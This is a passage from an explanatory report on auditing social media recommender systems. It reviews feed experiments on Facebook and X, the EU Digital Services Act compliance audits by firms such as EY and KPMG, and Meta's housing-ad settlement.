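The users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But their political knowledge, polarisation on issues, affective polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly. An output audit would have found large differences between the two feeds, and an auditor who treated exposure as harm would have been wrong about these attitudes over this period.

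A finding of no significant change does not rule out a small effect. In a commentary on this experiment and two related ones at Meta, Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations either way. For comparison, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Participants were also surveyed after about a month and a half on average, rather than three months. Cunningham thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these trials would measure, partly because they changed each participant's feed but not those of their friends and family.

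Cunningham concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise in polarisation. His multiplier doesn't quite support this, since 20 times 0.03 is 0.6, just over half of the rise. But he doubts that social media caused most of it, because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and other countries don't show a similar rise.

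The most serious criticism of the experiment concerns its comparison feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. In separate data from Meta, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

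Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less. This figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly. The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the one about attitudes. The experiment still compared two quite different feeds and found no detectable difference in opinions, but the algorithmic feed was a temporary version that Facebook didn't normally use.

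Bagchi and colleagues also worry that a company could improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did this, and the election was reason enough for its emergency measures. Critics have also questioned the study's independence. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it reportedly had no right to approve the paper before publication. Repeating the experiment would help settle these doubts, but Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, thinks this is practically impossible because the collaboration depended on unusually favourable conditions at Meta.

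Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either, so Meta's algorithms could have influenced users before the Meta trial began. Nobody has tested this by switching Meta's algorithms on for people who never had them. Gauthier and colleagues also cite evidence that people who leave Facebook become less polarised, as one would expect if polarisation came from the accounts they follow. Cunningham had already questioned that evidence. It comes from an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for a month, and about half of the effect came from a question about how often participants had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People would be expected to see less of such news without Facebook, and the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

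### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Researchers can also build their own feed instead of comparing the ones a platform offers. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted X's "For you" feed and reordered it before the user saw it. The reordering took about three seconds and didn't require X's permission.

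The experiment tested one kind of content, hostile political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, these made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. It had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, in two parallel trials. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, which then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%.

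| Outcome, from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval) | More hostile posts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

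Sadness followed the same pattern as anger, but neither effect was significant in the survey after the trial. There was no significant effect on time spent on X or on rates of likes and reposts. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Warmth changed by about the same amount in both trials, although one removed nearly all hostile posts and the other added comparatively few. Posts chosen to match a user's politics may have more influence than an average hostile post, or the similarity may be due to chance, since both intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero.

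The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is strong evidence that hostile posts affect people, but it doesn't measure how many of those posts X's algorithm adds. They suspect that the algorithm already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts get more engagement than others. However, they also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a recommender could promote political posts without favouring the hostile ones.

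The trial also does not show whether the effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people. One ranking moved compassionate and reasoned posts up and toxic ones down, and another added reliable news. Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so this is evidence that an effect can continue while the new ranking is in place, but not that it persists afterwards.

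### Using an effect study in an audit

An auditor needs a criterion with a threshold to use any of these results. Suppose a regulator had ruled that switching a feed on must not move users' political attitudes by more than 0.05 standard deviations in seven weeks. X's combined effect was 0.12, more than twice the limit, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.04, just below the limit. An auditor who had to prove a violation with 95% confidence would narrowly fail, while a company that had to prove compliance would fail by a wide margin. Before the trial begins, the regulator should decide whether the auditor must prove a violation or the company must prove compliance.

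A failure would apply to the whole feed as it was in the summer of 2023. The "For you" tab both added posts from strangers and reordered posts from accounts that people followed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also can't show whether the cause was a ranking weight, a source of candidates or something the model had learned. The code X released in 2026 doesn't help, because it describes a newer system. Piccardi and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause, but they isolated the effect of a type of post rather than a part of X's software.

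Judging a measured effect also requires an ethical criterion. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a shift towards conservative priorities isn't in itself a harm. It counts against X if the criterion is that a feed should not favour either side, and a shift towards liberal priorities would count equally. If the criterion is hostility between parties, X does fairly well in the same experiment.

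A single change can improve one outcome and worsen another. Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced polarisation but slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. People spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. A larger trial could measure these effects more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether less polarisation is worth a slightly worse experience.

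### Slow, rare and society-wide harms

People use platforms for years, and a feed might change their eating habits, trust in others or choice of friends too gradually for a seven-week trial to detect. Longer trials lose more participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 3,739 answered the final survey five months after the experiment began. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed, but they could check only the characteristics they had measured.

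These experiments would probably miss rare harms, as developers' small trials tend to. Suppose the toy feed doubles the risk of a serious eating disorder from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. With 2,500 in each, roughly the size of the X experiment, they would expect two or three cases in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

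Society-wide harms are hard to detect in a trial of any size, because they reach both the treatment and control groups. For example, a ranking algorithm that rewards angry posts might lead politicians to become angrier to get more attention. If this raised everyone's hostility by five points, including that of people with a chronological feed, and seeing more angry posts added one more point for those with the algorithm, a perfect trial would measure an effect of one point. The algorithm would actually have raised its users' hostility by six. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture such effects. They expect their rankings would do more good if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists might write differently.

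Simulation is one way to study a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and the other determines which of those they retweet. When a chronological feed replaced the recommender for every simulated user, users spread their attention across more accounts. The debate also became less segregated, meaning the politicians and outlets split less sharply into groups with separate audiences. Warning users about misinformation or prompting them to think about accuracy had almost no effect on segregation.

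A trial that surveys individuals would miss this change, because segregation is a property of the whole network. However, the model tracked changes in actual segregation only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61) and tended to overestimate its level. It also treats the politicians' and outlets' posting as fixed, so it can't show whether they would post differently under another ranking, as Stray and colleagues expect.

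A platform could test this more directly by assigning whole regions to different feeds, so that friends, local newspapers and local politicians in a region all had the same feed. But most countries have too few regions for a precise comparison, and national politicians would still write for every region at once.

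## Compliance audits required by law

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense, whereas academics and journalists choose which recommenders to study. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the European Commission added Roblox and Reddit as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine to the list of services covered, which already included social networks, shops and pornography sites.

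### From choosing an auditor to answering one

Suppose the toy feed now has enough EU users to come under Article 37. The company first chooses an auditing firm that meets the conditions in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a copy of the law's text. The firm must have no conflict of interest. It can't sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed rules, the company itself checks that the firm qualifies.

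The two sides then sign an agreement that lists the obligations the audit will cover, several of which concern recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and, where they offer several versions, to make it easy to switch between them. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 28 protects minors and bans adverts that target them by profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce risks.

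Before the audit starts, the company must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. It must also provide access to data, staff, premises and test environments. The auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each obligation and plans the audit to reduce that risk. The aim is "reasonable assurance", which the rules define as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

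For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose the toy feed offers a version without profiling, but the setting switches back whenever someone closes the app. If the auditor finds that this breaks Article 38, the overall opinion is negative.

The auditor must then recommend a remedy and a deadline. The company has one month to adopt an implementation report, in which it lists what it will do or justifies doing something else. It can therefore reject a recommendation without automatically breaking Article 37. The auditor can't impose fines, but the Commission may use the audit in its own supervision.

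### Gathering evidence under ISAE 3000

The first DSA auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Solarova and colleagues list five methods of gathering evidence that these auditors took from financial auditing. For the toy feed's version without profiling, these methods might work as follows.

| Method | What the auditor could do |
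|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the code and settings that switch profiling off |
| Observation | Watch an engineer switch it off |
| Inquiry | Ask the product manager whether the feed still uses viewing history |
| Confirmation | Ask an outside data supplier whether it still receives users' histories |
| Re-performance | Switch profiling off on a test account and compare the recommendations |

Re-performance comes closest to the output audits that researchers run. The auditor would have to close and reopen the app to discover that the setting switches back.

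Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit systems that rarely change. A rule that two managers must approve every payment will probably still apply next month unless somebody changes it, but a recommender can behave differently by then because users have supplied new data.

### The first audits of four platforms

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers read about 180 pages of public reports, so the confidential annexes may describe further tests that they did not see.

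| Platform | Recommender controls | Protection of minors |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options | EY said it had validated how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY checked that users could find and change the options | EY accepted users' stated age as the test of who is a minor |
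| TikTok | KPMG couldn't establish that the options had worked throughout the period | KPMG gave no conclusion on the general duty, because of a Commission investigation |

EY's check of Facebook and Instagram shows that a control exists, but not whether it has any effect. The two reports were nearly identical, although the platforms differ.

The test for minors was weak in another way, because Meta relied on the age a user had entered. The ban on profiling applies when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18, but a 15-year-old who registered as 19 counted as an adult. For minors who gave their real age, Meta removed all adverts, which is more than the law requires.

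TikTok's audit was less favorable than the others. KPMG admitted in its assessment of the platform's recommender controls that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the system. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors reached negative conclusions when they acknowledged such limits and positive ones when they made unsupported claims.

The most likely explanation is that the firms checked different things. EY checked whether YouTube's options worked when it tried them. KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's had worked all year, which is closer to what the law requires, since each audit must cover the whole period since the last one. KPMG couldn't reconstruct this because TikTok had changed its recommenders too often. It's also possible that TikTok really was less compliant, since the comparison includes only two firms and only one platform audited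 by KPMG.

Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the obligation. An auditor who lacks evidence should instead explain why no conclusion was possible. KPMG was therefore too harsh on TikTok if it reached a negative conclusion only because evidence was missing. EY was too generous to platforms whose controls it had barely tested.

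### Companies that define their own obligations

The law doesn't define many of the terms that an auditor has to apply. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, published in February 2025, compares how platforms defined them. For example, switching between recommenders has to be "directly and easily accessible". Pinterest took this to mean a pop-up at first and a couple of clicks in the settings later. Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users", which doesn't limit how many menus a user has to go through. TikTok's definition was blacked out, and the audits of YouTube and X contained no definition.

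The audits differed as much in their testing as in their definitions. The institute considers YouTube's audit the most robust because EY checked the actual recommendations. Facebook's audit seems to have relied mainly on documents and a sample change to a recommender. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, had to cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts weren't available.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had agreed with Meta not to give legal interpretations. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added any definitions Meta had supplied. This may explain why EY raised no objection to Facebook's feed without profiling. Campaigners had complained that the setting didn't persist, a problem the toy feed also has, but EY had never established that Article 38 requires a lasting choice.

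Holznagel blames the auditors. He accepts that the rules require them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks, but thinks this can only cover ways of measuring, because auditors must assess compliance with the law. However, the same rules also say that if a platform complies by its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which counts against his reading. The Commission seems to have expected companies' benchmarks to carry some weight, so it probably needs to change the rules as well as urge auditors to be bolder.

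Holznagel's most serious finding is that EY's report on YouTube declined to give any form of assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording. Such an audit doesn't establish whether a recommender behaves acceptably, even if every conclusion in it is positive.

### Whether later audits improved

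The second round of reports came out in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 of them. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in presenting the system favorably.

| Conclusions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, all obligations | 11% | 6% |
| Negative, recommender duties (Articles 27 and 38) | 13% to 25%, depending on the duty | 0% |
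| Overall opinions that were negative | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinion hardly changed because one failure is enough to make it negative. If a platform had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would get a negative overall opinion about 95% of the time. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform complies.

Under the rules, an overall opinion can be negative only if the conclusion on at least one obligation is negative, but even this simple rule caused confusion. According to KPMG's analysis, X had no negative conclusions but got a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason.

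The better results for recommenders could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or both. Auditors still complained that many platforms didn't explain how they weight their parameters. More reports included a table of conclusions, which makes them easier to compare. But auditors were still inconsistent in disclosing how they had tested each obligation, so KPMG's figures are weak evidence of better methods.

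A platform can also meet Articles 27 and 38 and still send a girl one dieting video after another, because these articles only require it to explain its recommendations and give users a choice about them. Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce risks, is more relevant to her. Only 30% of auditors' conclusions on its main requirement were fully positive, and for 17% of platforms the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion.

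*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December 2026, when some were still unpublished. Most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This is an improvement because it gives auditors a benchmark that the companies didn't write. FTI Consulting found that Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year running, and rejected its argument that age checks would push people towards less safe sites. Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site.

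### How a finding expires

An audit finding can become outdated before anyone outside the company reads it. According to Google's implementation report, EY completed its second audit, covering June 2024 to May 2025, on 27 August 2025. The second-round reports became public around the end of November, when a test from the start of the audit period was almost a year and a half old.

A feed that passes such a test can fail it after the model is retrained. Suppose an auditor tests the toy feed in June and finds one extreme-dieting video in 50, which is within the limit of two. In July a dieting craze produces thousands of new shares, the company retrains the model on them, and the feed shows a teenager six such videos in 50.

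Auditors would be more likely to catch violations if they tested more often. If the toy feed broke the limit on one day in ten, at random, an auditor who tested on a single day would have a 10% chance of catching it. Testing on 30 random days would raise the chance to 96%. The Commission's rules already require any sample to represent the whole audit period and reflect changes to the service.

Besides a nightly test, continuous monitoring would require the company to keep a dated record of each model version, ranking weight and filter, so that an auditor could connect a sudden rise in dieting videos with whatever changed that day. Major changes should trigger extra tests. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a feed that never broke the limit, so a larger test should follow each alarm. Someone would also need the power to make the company act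 on a confirmed breach before the annual report.

### Adding behavioural tests to official audits

Solarova and colleagues propose that official audits use more behavioural tests, in which simulated users interact with the live platform for days or weeks. Traditional methods would still cover matters such as governance and security, which simulated users cannot observe.

One example is an audit that tests whether a platform obeys the ban on profiling minors for adverts. Auditors would set up one group of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25, and give both the same range of interests, such as gaming and beauty. The accounts might use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. Auditors would then count the adverts that matched each account's interests. If the minors' accounts didn't get significantly fewer of these adverts than the adults' accounts, the auditors would conclude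 that the platform was profiling minors.

This rule could fail a platform that complied or pass one that didn't. A small study might find no significant difference even if the platform profiled only adults, so a compliant platform would fail. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could pass, although the law bans the practice completely. Comparing minors with each other would be better. If 15-year-olds who watch gaming videos get more gaming adverts than 15-year-olds who watch beauty videos, the platform may be using their histories. Auditors would still have to check that the adverts weren't simply matched to the video on the screen.

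Solarova and colleagues concede that these accounts would have the same weaknesses as researchers' sock puppets. Unlike most researchers, official auditors can ask for the platform's logs and count the dieting videos shown to all users under 18. They can then use simulated accounts to check that the logs are accurate.

The Commission's rules already allow data scraping, adversarial testing and tests on live systems, but they require an auditor to test an algorithm only in some cases, such as when there are reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel thinks any auditor should have such doubts after so many leaks and studies about recommenders. Making the tests compulsory would remove the need to argue about whether there are reasonable doubts.

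The main objection to compulsory tests is that platforms differ too much for one standard. A limit of two dieting videos in 50 might suit TikTok but would be irrelevant to Google Maps or Wikipedia. Companies could also learn to pass a fixed test while their systems kept changing. Solarova and colleagues accept that too much standardisation could produce such rigid rules.

The objection is stronger against common thresholds than against common standards of evidence. Regulators could require every auditor to test what a control does, publish the sample size and error rate, and repeat the test after major changes, while letting the threshold vary by service. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly asks for shared definitions of key terms and minimum standards for data and documentation.

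### A numerical limit for housing adverts

The United States has already tried a fixed numerical standard on one company, Meta. In June 2022 the Justice Department settled a lawsuit alleging that Meta had broken the Fair Housing Act, partly by using algorithms that relied on traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing adverts. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw the adverts.

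In January 2023 the two sides agreed on the numbers. They defined variance as the gap between the people eligible to see an advert and the people who actually saw it. If half of the eligible audience are women, for example, but women get only 40% of the showings, the variance by sex is 10%. For most housing adverts on its platforms, Meta had to meet these targets by the end of 2023:

| Trait | Permitted variance | Share of adverts that had to meet it |
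|---|---|---|
| Sex | At most 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | At most 10% | 81.0% |

Meta's Variance Reduction System measures the audience once enough people have seen an advert, then adjusts how strongly the advert competes for later ad slots. An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify that Meta met the targets, and a federal court could enforce the settlement.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system using only tools available to ordinary advertisers. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget bought less exposure to housing adverts. The researchers tried another method that reduced costs and reached more people in every group, which suggests that this side effect was avoidable.

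They also criticise the target. Suppose an advert whose eligible audience is half women reaches 700 men and 300 women, a variance of 20%. If the system changes this to 330 men and 270 women, the variance falls to 5% and the advert passes, but fewer women have seen it. The settlement also counts showings instead of people, so ten showings to one woman count as much as one showing to each of ten women. And Meta could have met the targets by applying the system only to small advertisers.

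Under the settlement, court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the targets no longer bind Meta.

Even with these faults, compliance with the settlement was much easier to check than compliance with a standard like "directly and easily accessible". The settlement also addressed an easier problem, because the advertiser's eligible audience provides a natural baseline, and there is no such baseline for how many dieting videos a teenager's feed should contain.

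### Auditors and the companies that pay them

A DSA auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the audited company decides whom to hire the following year. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks. Albert (2025) recounts in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed the influence of its recommender. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing legal uncertainty and the Commission's own investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO.

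BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on duties the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed that advice when it audited X. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the law doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, but the change meant X no longer had a negative conclusion on those duties.

Auditors have declined to judge some obligations that the Commission is investigating, though these are where the public has most reason to want a second opinion. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks, which the Commission accused TikTok of breaching in November 2026. Auditors say that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts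 them. Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation and that confidential findings could be blacked out.

Weak audits also invite the charge of "audit-washing". The German Marshall Fund paper warns that they can be worse than none, because they can excuse the harms they were supposed to prevent. Most overall opinions in the DSA audits are negative, and few companies would publicize those, so the charge doesn't fit the audits as a whole. It fits some individual conclusions better, because a platform can cite a positive conclusion on its recommender controls even if the auditor checked only that a menu existed.

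Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation of auditing firms, publicly funded auditors and adversarial audits as neglected remedies. Rotation alone would do little, since X's change of auditor was itself a rotation. It would work better if a regulator assigned the auditor and collected the fee from the platform, so that firms would not risk losing a client by being critical. Researchers could also recheck a sample of each audit if auditors published enough about their methods.

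A regulator would still need to insist that the platform act, because a company can ignore a critical audit until the Commission intervenes. Pornhub has twice received a negative conclusion from an auditor it pays, so auditors do sometimes criticize the companies they depend on.
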